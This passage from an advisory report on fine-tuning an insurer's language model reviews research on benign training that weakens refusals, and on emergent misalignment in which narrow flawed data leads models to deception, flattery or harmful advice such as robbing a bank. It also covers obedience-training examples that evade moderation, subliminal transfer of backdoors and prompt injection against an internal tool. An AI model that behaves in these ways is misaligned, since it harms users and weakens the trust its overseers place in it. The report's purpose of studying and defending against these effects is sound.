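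This is strong evidence about where the change occurs, but it doesn't prove that the change causes the weaker refusals, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. The near-perfect result at the end of the request also depends partly on the choice of test requests. When Cao and colleagues used requests from other sources, the weakened models kept 84% of the original separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. The distinction therefore largely survives fine-tuning, though perhaps not completely.

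### The first words of an answer

The location of the change fits an earlier finding that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Once an answer starts that way, a refusal usually follows, even from a model without safety training. When the researchers made a version of Llama-2-7B without safety training begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they gave the safety-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

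Harmless data could disrupt these openings by accident. Chat models learn to start helpful answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help", whereas a company's examples often go straight to the answer. Suppose the model gives the first token of a company's example a probability of 1% and a typical later token 80%. The training error is −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6 for the first token, about 20 times the −ln(0.8) ≈ 0.22 for the later one. Training therefore adjusts the model most at the start of the answer. This removes the friendly opening, but may also make "I cannot" less likely after a harmful request.

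The speed of the damage supports this explanation. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations from the Samsum dataset. The model's share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.1% after ten weight updates, and was only slightly higher, at 25.5%, after more than 600.

A more direct test was less conclusive. Limiting how far training on Samsum could change the first five tokens reduced the share from 23.4% to 3.2%, but a weak limit applied equally to every token reduced it to 3.9%, so protecting the first tokens specifically made little difference with this dataset. The explanation also doesn't easily account for GSM8K. Its solutions begin without a greeting, yet training on them leaves refusals mostly intact. Perhaps chat models already answer mathematics problems that way, so training has little to change.

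*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that template tokens inserted partway through an answer give a much clearer signal of harmfulness than the answer's own tokens, which fits the probe results. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard training method with one that introduces safety examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. Shallow safety training thus seems to result from common training methods and may become less of a problem as developers change them.

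### Forgetting and conflicting examples

In 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might make a model forget its safety training. The probe results are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and add that refusals return quickly. After they weakened a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought its compliance with harmful requests back to zero. This suggests that the model did not have to relearn from nothing how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

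Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Making one fine-tuned model begin its answers with "I'm sorry" cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1%. The paper takes this as a sign that fine-tuning had not erased the model's knowledge of what is harmful, but a similar opening also worked on the version of Llama-2-7B that had never had safety training.

They also copied the internal state of the final layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had over compliant words at the start of the answer. But the final layer comes just before the model computes its token probabilities, so replacing its state should restore most of the output wherever the problem began. In five of the eight models that Cao and colleagues examined, the change was already visible halfway through the layers.

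Another theory is that training on some harmless examples happens to push the weights in the opposite direction from safety training, in which case a company could find and remove those examples. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. After training on them, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. A second selection method gave 66.7%, and for one version of the model it did more harm than random selection. Removing the worst examples may reduce the damage, but it is not a reliable safeguard.

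Forgetting probably contributes more to the loss of refusals when training is long or harsh. In the full fine-tuning run with 5,000 examples, the model lost its general knowledge along with its refusals. Early in training, by contrast, refusals weaken far more than other abilities.

### Models trained on speech

The insurer might also want to train a model on recorded calls. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) took three models that accept speech and fine-tuned them on harmless spoken questions and answers. In the worst case, the share of harmful spoken requests that Kimi-Audio answered harmfully rose from 4.6% to 87.1%.

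The 87.1% came from the quarter of the dataset that was closest in meaning to harmful requests, which the researchers had selected to test their theory. Every example in it was harmless. A random quarter gave 5.4%, a random half 2.9% and a random three-quarters 32.7%. Ordinary call recordings would therefore probably do much less damage, but the random results vary too much to predict how much damage.

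Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detected harmful requests but no longer refused them. In two of the models, the signal associated with refusal weakened in the later layers, while the part that processes sound did not change. A written safety instruction also brought harmful answers close to zero. For one of these two models, though, the researchers calculated the refusal signal using only one request that the original model had answered. They also state that fine-tuning destroys both detection and refusal in text models, but the results from Cao and colleagues contradict this.

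Transcribing the recordings before training could help or hurt, depending on the model. Audio Flamingo 3 went from 7.7% to 20.2% after training on a selected quarter of the speech, but to 2.1% after training on transcripts of the same material. Qwen2.5-Omni showed the opposite pattern, with 9.4% after speech and 16.4% after transcripts. If customers will speak to a model, the company has to include spoken requests in its safety tests.

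### Cisco's figures

Managers may know of this problem from Cisco, which reports that fine-tuned models were more than three times as susceptible to jailbreaks as the original and over 22 times as likely to give a harmful response. Cisco sells a product that tests models for such weaknesses and promotes it on the page where it gives these figures.

Cisco compared Llama-2-7B with three versions that Microsoft researchers had trained for biomedicine, finance and law. It gave each model 250 jailbreak prompts and scored the answers from 0 to 4. The average compliance score was 0.54 for the original and 1.66 to 1.73 for the trained versions. The "three times" figure is the ratio of these averages, so it doesn't mean that three times as many attacks succeeded.

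The second figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of harmful answers divided by the number of all other answers. The original model gave answers with a harmfulness score above 1 in 1.6% of cases, and the trained versions did so in 26.4% to 27.6%. Such answers became about 17 times as common, and their odds rose by a factor of 22.

A seventeenfold increase is still serious, and it is plausible given the other studies. But the figures come from one old model under deliberate attack. The training data also mixed specialist texts with general instructions, the kind of data that did the most damage in the tests by Cao and colleagues. We therefore can't tell from Cisco's results whether the medical, financial or legal material caused the increase.

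### Which company data are risky

None of these studies used an insurer's letters, so the insurer has to judge which dataset its data most resembles. Letters look more like Alpaca and Dolly than like GSM8K, because they answer many kinds of request in free prose. Sorting incoming documents into fixed categories looks more like a task-specific dataset. The insurer should therefore expect version C's refusals to weaken noticeably if it trains the model on letters, and has reason to expect less damage if it trains a document sorter.

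The division between instruction data and task data is only a rough guide. In 2024, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three narrow tasks. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on summarising conversations and to 15.4% after training on turning questions into database queries, but only to 3.3% after training on mathematics. Many companies want models for the first two tasks. Gemma-1.1-7B's share of harmful answers barely changed after any of the three, but the researchers trained it with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) a quarter as large as Llama's. In the 2023 experiments, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, so the settings may explain part of the difference between the two models.

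The subject of the data predicts even less, as results from medical models show:

- MedQA didn't raise harmful compliance by 10 points in any of the 24 models that Cao and colleagues trained on it.
- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke safety rules less often and the other seven did not, with no significant difference overall.
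- *JMedEthicBench* (2026) finds that medical training lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85.

A medical model can also become less safe in ways that a refusal test would miss. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically trained version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure, including how it handled contradictory information. If version C summarises injury claims, missing a contradiction between two medical reports could matter more than answering a question about bank robbery. Training on a narrow task can sometimes cause broad misbehaviour too, but that is a separate problem.

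All of this assumes the data is harmless. Stanford HAI notes that harmless datasets did less damage than deliberately harmful ones. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on 100 harmful examples, its answers to 91.8% of harmful requests received the highest harmfulness rating. The fraud team's notes on staging accidents could have a similar effect if they were included in the training data as example answers.

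Examples that look harmless can also be dangerous. In 2023, Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations that taught a model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent. OpenAI's moderation software flagged none of them, but training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers to as much as 87.3%. A company should therefore be wary of examples that teach a model always to agree with the user, even if it only wants to improve customer service.

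### Larger models and models that reason

Cao and colleagues tested no models above 32 billion weights, and Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion. Results for the three ordinary Qwen3 models hint slightly that larger size helps preserve refusals. After LoRA training on instruction data, the highest harmful compliance was 33.7% at 8 billion weights, 35.8% at 14 billion and 21.9% at 32 billion. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and their developer post-trained the largest one with a different method.

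In *JMedEthicBench*, however, the 32-billion-weight model lost more of its safety score than the smaller one did. Fine-tuning on Alpaca also raised the rate of harmful answers by more percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a leading commercial model in 2023, than for Llama-2-7B-Chat. A company that fine-tunes a model with several hundred billion weights should assume that the problem may occur, but these studies don't show how severe it would be.

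Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and fine-tuning can disrupt that. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, on the same datasets. Before fine-tuning, it completed its reasoning for 249 of 288 harmful requests. After fine-tuning on instruction data, which contains answers without reasoning, it almost stopped reasoning. The researchers left it out of their main results because they could no longer compare its answers fairly. If the insurer fine-tuned a reasoning model on finished letters, the model might lose the ability the insurer had chosen it for.

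Some evidence suggests that training data with reasoning weakens refusals less. When Roh and colleagues trained two of their speech models on examples that included reasoning, harmful answers rose less on one test and fell on the other. In some cases the model began to comply, then changed course while reasoning. None of these experiments covers reinforcement fine-tuning.

### Weaker refusals in an internal tool

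A claims handler has little reason to ask version C how to rob a bank, and could find similar information elsewhere. The number of harmful answers depends on both how many harmful requests a model receives and what share of them it fulfils.

Suppose handlers send version C 500,000 requests a year, of which ten are harmful. At the original Llama-3.1-8B's rate of 0.7%, the insurer would expect almost no harmful answers. At 47%, the middle result of the model's three LoRA runs on Alpaca, it would expect about five. If the insurer opened the same model to customers and received 5,000 harmful requests a year, it would expect 35 harmful answers at the lower rate and about 2,350 at the higher rate. Real requests will differ from test requests, but this hardly affects the decision because the gap between internal and public use is so large.

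In the 2023 experiments, refusals consistently weakened most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Fraud is especially plausible inside an insurer, where a dishonest claims handler might ask for a convincing invoice for a repair that never took place. Many other chatbots could write one, but version C might have access to real claims that make the invoice more believable. The insurer should therefore test requests about insurance fraud separately, because a good average result could hide a weakness there.

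Outsiders can also reach an internal tool through prompt injection. Refusals do little against an injected instruction to pay a repair bill, but they could stop an obviously harmful one, such as writing a message that tricks other customers into giving up their passwords. A fine-tuned model may be more likely to write that message, and if it can also send email, the harm can spread beyond the claims department.

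For a drafting tool that only injury handlers use and that can't send anything itself, the insurer could reasonably accept somewhat weaker refusals in return for much better letters. It should reconsider that decision before letting customers use the model or giving it a new tool.

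## When training on a narrow task changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning can make a model give harmful or deceptive answers to people who didn't ask for them, on subjects that never appeared in the training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from weakened refusals, which lead to harm only when someone asks the model for something harmful.

This kind of change can affect far more users than a loss of refusals does, because ordinary requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. If version C gave harmful advice in 0.1% of its answers to the handlers' 500,000 requests a year, the handlers would receive 500 harmful answers a year and have no reason to expect them.

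### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without comment or warning. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who complained about their husband.

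The researchers measured the effect by asking each model eight open questions many times. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for agreement and above 50 for coherence. After training, the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to about 20% for GPT-4o and reached about 50% for GPT-4.1, but stayed close to zero for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5.

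The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. This training did not produce similar misalignment, so the flawed code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters. An assistant that supplies a flaw for a lesson is helping the user, rather than deceiving them by hiding the flaw in their program.

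They also compared these models with one trained to accept harmful requests. That model complied with such requests but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a company that tests only whether a model refuses such requests could miss the misalignment.

### Features that represent a character

Training on bad advice has a similar effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Each set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice made suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

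To look for a cause inside the model, the researchers worked in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal state down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. It found about 2.1 million.
2. They ran the original and misaligned models on the same 44 prompts and listed the features that had become more active.
3. They added the 1,000 leading candidates, one at a time, to the original model's internal state, and subtracted the most effective ones from the misaligned models.
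4. They read the texts that activated those features most.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other strong features respond to sarcasm.

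Their explanation starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text written in the voices of many characters, including villains. If fine-tuning then favours bad advice, it can strengthen a villain feature in the model, which makes that advice more likely. The same feature influences answers on other subjects, so they change too. The explanation also fits the teaching control, since a helpful character would supply flawed code to someone who asked for it.

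*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation, because the researchers changed the features and saw the behaviour change. It doesn't show that one feature explains every case, and some features that caused misalignment when added did not remove it when subtracted.

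The effect also seemed easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model further on about 120 examples of secure code, misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of sound health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, and some other bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels.

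A company should therefore not rely on a small amount of good data to repair the model completely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites experiments in which three common remedies reduced misalignment, but some of it reappeared in particular contexts, including after harmless prompts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that surface properties of the training data may explain part of the effect, and calls for tests that control for answer length.

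### How common the effect is

The 20% figure for GPT-4o partly reflects the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers picked the eight questions because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Some bad answers may also not indicate a wider change in behaviour. One of the eight questions asks how to make a quick buck, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that a model trained on risky financial advice would plausibly answer it badly anyway.

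However, selective questions can't explain all the results. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 prompts outside the subject of the training data. Models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice still gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

Attempts to reproduce the insecure-code result have had mixed success. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open-weight models they found it consistently only in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. The two consistently affected models each have more than 200 billion weights. The insurer's model has only 8 billion, but its smaller size may not protect it.

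A small model that is fairly resistant to training on flawed code can still be vulnerable to training on flawed advice. Vetter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security, and it gave misaligned answers to 22.9%, 23.8% and 27.1% of the original questions, respectively. After training on correct answers in the same fields, the rate was never above 0.42%.

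The format of the data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), rewriting the training prompts in another format without changing their content reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked the model to reply in the form of code, like the training examples. A company that trains a model on letters could miss a problem if it tests the model only with casual chat questions.

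Even odd but harmless training data can lead to a low rate of misaligned answers. *Position* (2026) reports misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers after training on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. For comparison, it cites an earlier study that found 4.0% after training on insecure code. Rates this low are weak evidence that a model has learned anything malicious from its data.

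### Newer models

In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published a broader test. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 flawed datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate after it, their measure is

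(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result. If a model deceived users on 50% of the test items before training and 71% after, the shift would be 0.42.

| Model | Average of eight behaviours | Deception | Invented facts | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
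| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least on average, which is encouraging, although deception rose sharply in Gemma 4. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and LoRA left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers untouched, so the training may simply have had less effect on it. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be due to lower competence. Each result comes from a single training run.

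When the researchers trained the models on good answers to the same prompts, they found almost no misalignment. The flawed answers are therefore a much more likely cause than fine-tuning in general.

The original eight questions did not detect some of these changes. On average across the models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but raised discrimination by 0.18 on the new measure. Training on flattery or invented facts shifted behaviour more than twice as much as training on incorrect financial advice, although models trained on the financial advice scored slightly worse on the original questions.

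### Ordinary business data

None of these studies trained a model on a real company's records. The closest evidence comes from *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used 17 models and 32 datasets. Six of the datasets contained checked answers on subjects such as law, health and education. The study treated the small changes these caused as the baseline and counted only larger rises in bad behaviour. It therefore can't show that good business data has no effect, but the near-zero results for correct advice in the other studies suggest that any effect is small.

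Chen and colleagues took 1,000 everyday chatbot conversations from UltraChat, a public collection. All had passed content moderation, but training on them still added some misalignment on multiple-choice tests. Removing suspicious conversations often reduced it, but the benefit was unclear in longer, open-ended tests.

A company also can't rely on a chatbot to read its training data and predict whether fine-tuning will cause bad behaviour. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted whether a dataset would increase a particular bad behaviour 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, when guessing would be right half the time. A system built for the purpose reached 69.7%, which is accurate enough to be useful as a warning but not to approve a dataset.

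The insurer's letters may be less likely to cause misalignment because people wrote them. Vetter and colleagues collected human-written web pages that strongly activated harmful character features, and training on them did not reliably cause misalignment. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, training on those produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers. However, letters to customers usually answer a request, which few web pages do, so the letters may be closer to the riskier question-and-answer data.

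### Traits passed on through unrelated text

Companies often use one model's output to train another. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this can transfer traits that are nowhere to be seen in the text, an effect they call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. An instruction tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the researchers then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
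2. Software discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. The researchers train a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The trait can also be harmful. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026) of the published study, student models trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher model gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

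The transfer occurs mainly when teacher and student share a base model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that researchers did not observe it when the base models differed. Nature Asia notes that the mechanism remains unclear. One plausible reason is that the same weights produce both a model's numbers and its preferences. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, learning to imitate the teacher's numbers could also shift the student's preferences toward the teacher's.

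Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the share was 20.8% with a rank-8 LoRA adapter, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, usually weakened when the system prompt differed from the one used in training, and did not appear in Llama 3.1. This is only limited reassurance for the insurer, which plans to use LoRA and would probably keep the same system prompt throughout.

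Other work suggests that the problem extends beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that models can also pass on learned abilities and backdoors in this way, though it can't explain why the transfer is stronger in some settings than in others. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites a study in which tendencies and backdoors passed between model families and survived filtering and paraphrasing. Using a different base model lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

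Preply trained a Qwen model on GPT-5.4's annotations, so its main concern was visible mistakes in those annotations. The insurer could create a riskier arrangement without noticing if version C drafts letters, handlers approve them, and the insurer later uses them to train a replacement from the same base model. Any odd trait in version C could pass to the replacement, even if every letter reads well. The insurer should record which model drafted each letter and, where it can, train on letters that staff wrote. If it buys synthetic data, it should ask which model wrote the data and whether anyone had fine-tuned that model.

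### Company datasets that resemble the risky ones

| Company data | Closest data in the studies | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Old code with unmarked security flaws | Insecure code | Strong effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, weak or absent in many open-weight models |
| Letters with wrong advice or wrongly rejected claims | Bad medical, legal and financial advice | Strong effect, even in models with 7 to 9 billion weights |
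| Records of staff gaming targets | Cheating on programming tests | More deception, but no broad misalignment in OpenAI's experiment |
| Replies that agree with customers whatever the facts | Flattery | Larger average shift than incorrect financial advice |
| Reviewed code and checked answers | Secure code and correct advice | Little or no misalignment |
| Security lessons that label their flawed examples | Insecure code requested for teaching | No similar effect in GPT-4o |
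| Documents sorted into the right categories | No close match | Probably low risk, since the answers are correct |

Staff gaming their targets may be the hardest of these to recognise. If handlers have to close 40 claims a week, some may write to customers that a claim is settled when a payment is still outstanding. The letters would be polite and well written, but a model trained on them would learn to mislead customers.

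A few mistakes scattered through a large archive are less worrying. In experiments with 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues first saw mild misalignment when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5%, when the model's answers to the test questions did not yet show misalignment. Suppose the insurer checks 400 of its 15,000 cleaned letters against the policies and finds wrong advice in 12. That is 3% of the sample, which suggests about 450 such letters in the whole set.

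One team's error rate could still be far above the average. If 360 of those letters came from a storm-damage team that wrote 1,200 in total, a separate adapter trained on that team's letters would learn from data that is 30% wrong. The insurer should measure the error rate in each training set it uses. It should check letters that reject claims most closely, because a wrong one can look as professional as a correct one until someone compares it with the policy.

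## Fine-tuning while preserving safe behaviour

A company can often keep most of a model's refusals through choices it makes before, during and after training. Researchers have mostly tested these choices one at a time, so it is unclear how much they help when combined.

### Choosing a base model

The safest starting point is a version that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests, usually labelled "instruct" or "chat". In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve published versions of OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights. The pre-trained version gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public test set. The figure was 3.9% for the final instruct version and 7.6% for the final version trained to reason before answering.

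The two final versions also differed in their training data, so reasoning may not explain the gap. Qwen3 allows a fairer comparison because users can switch its reasoning on and off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers from 16.4% to 18.9% in the 4-billion-weight model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-weight model, though the second increase could be due to chance. The insurer's letters need little reasoning, so an instruct model is the better default for version C.

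A model that rarely gives unsafe answers before fine-tuning may still give them afterwards. In *Skin-Deep* (2026), Qwen-2.5-7B complied with none of 50 harmful requests before training and with all of them after LoRA training on ten harmless examples. Guo and colleagues measured only 9.1% in the same model after 5,000 examples, so the training settings or the way of counting must have differed greatly. Cao and colleagues also found that starting scores were a poor guide to safety after training. Llama-3.1-8B started with a much lower rate of harmful compliance than Gemma-3-12B, yet the rate rose by at least 10 points in nine of its 15 LoRA versions, compared with four of Gemma's 15. A short trial on the company's own data is a better way to choose between models than comparing their starting scores.

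### Why toxicity filters miss damaging examples

A toxicity filter estimates whether a text is harmful to read, but the damage from fine-tuning depends on how training on that text changes the model's weights. A cheerful list of baking tips is harmless to read, but training on it weakens refusals if it also makes the model less likely to start an answer with "I cannot". The filter cannot detect this effect because it examines only the text.

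In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless conversation summaries and 100 bad examples, either openly harmful or taken from the conversations that Qi and colleagues wrote to teach a model total obedience. Their filter, also called GradShield, estimates how training on each example would change the balance between "I", which often begins a refusal, and "Sure", which often begins a compliant answer.

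| Filter applied to the training data | Harmful compliance: openly harmful examples | Harmful compliance: obedience examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation software | 75% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 1% |

None of the filters noticeably reduced the quality of the summaries. GradShield takes about as long as one extra pass through the data, but a company needs it only if the trained model fails a safety test. Hu and colleagues therefore train and test the model before deciding whether to filter the data.

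### Scoring each example by its effect on the weights

GradShield was built to find a minority of bad examples. A company whose data is entirely harmless needs a method that ranks ordinary examples by risk, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, propose one called SQSD. It works in four steps:

1. Train one copy of the model to prefer safe answers and another on about 3,000 unsafe ones. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives a "safety direction" and a "danger direction", which record how every weight moved.
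2. For each training example z, calculate how a single training step on it would change each grid of weights m.
3. Scale that change to length 1 and call it uₘ. Measure how closely it points along the danger direction dₘ and the safety direction sₘ, which also have length 1.
4. Subtract the second result from the first and add up the differences over all grids:

risk(z) = Σₘ (uₘ · dₘ − uₘ · sₘ).

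Each product is 1 if the two directions are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose training on a letter would move every grid slightly towards danger (0.03) and less towards safety (0.01). The difference is 0.02 per grid, so the letter scores 4.48 over the 224 grids in Llama-3.1-8B.

To test the scores, Wang and colleagues took five groups of 1,000 examples from each dataset, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and trained a separate model on each group. The table shows each model's harmful compliance, using the better of two danger directions.

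| Training examples | Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | Qwen3-8B, Dolly | Qwen3-8B, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest group | 79.8% | 65.8% | 71.3% | 50.9% |
| Second | 57.3% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 19.1% |
| Third | 37.5% | 25.5% | 10.2% | 18.7% |
| Fourth | 5.3% | 9.6% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Least risky group | 4.7% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

These are large differences between examples from the same harmless dataset. The training settings were deliberately harsh, with ten passes through the data, so the order of the groups is more reliable for the insurer than the percentages. With SQSD, harmful compliance fell steadily from group to group in 10 of 12 tests. A simpler method, which used an existing program to rate the safety of each answer, produced a steady fall in only one of six tests, but it separated the riskiest group from the least risky almost as well as SQSD did with its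 weaker danger direction.

Scores from Qwen3-8B also ranked the data correctly for Qwen3-32B, where harmful compliance fell from 28.9% with the riskiest group to 2.0% with the least risky. The scores worked less well across model families. In Llama, even the group that Qwen's scores rated least risky led to 28.0% harmful compliance.

SQSD takes some skill to run. Without the scaling in step 3, short answers score too high and the ranking becomes unreliable. The calculation has to start from a version of the model in which small changes to the weights clearly affect safety, and the company has to find that version by experiment. It must also create a deliberately harmful copy of the model and keep it secure. The score doesn't measure how useful an example is, so removing high-scoring letters could remove some of the most useful ones.

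Choosing a different kind of data may be simpler. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on three harmless datasets. The model complied with 16.0% of harmful requests after training on Dolly and 18.5% after Alpaca, but only 0.2% after training on 50,000 examples from ORCA, whose answers include detailed reasoning. The ORCA model also followed instructions at least as well as the other two. Business letters that give reasons for a decision may therefore be safer training data than those that only state it, though nobody appears to have tested this.

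### LoRA, learning rate and number of steps

LoRA is the better first choice because full fine-tuning weakened refusals more in tests by Cao and colleagues. Kim and colleagues found the same with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Dolly, where LoRA reduced harmful compliance from 16.0% to 3.7%. However, it also lowered the score on harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks from 80.5% to 73.3%.

A company should prefer a low learning rate and a large batch size (the number of examples used for each adjustment), because small adjustments based on many examples keep the model closer to its original weights. If a server lacks the memory for a large batch, the software can get nearly the same effect by adding up the results of several small batches before it changes the weights.

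Kim and colleagues adjusted only such settings and cut harmful compliance from 63.5% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% in Phi-3. The models again did worse on harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, by 8.6 and 5.2 points. Finding good settings also took many trial runs.

Older results also link higher learning rates to more harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca in batches of 16, raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ roughly doubled the share of most-harmful answers, from 23.6% to 46.4%. Batches of 128 lowered these figures to 16.1% and 34.2%. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness climbed to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵.

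The evidence on training length is less consistent. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and science questions. Safety usually worsened during the first two passes and then recovered, and after five passes the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as before training. Wang and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained Qwen3-8B on Dolly at a very low learning rate. The model's safety score fell from about 5 to 4 as its weights moved in an unsafe direction, then dropped sharply to below 1 even though that movement had slowed.

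The difference may come from the data, since Dolly contains general instructions and the other study used narrow tasks. Either way, a company can't assume that a model that is safe halfway through fine-tuning will be safe at the end. It should save copies during training and test several. A shorter training run also limits memorisation.

### Mixing in safety examples

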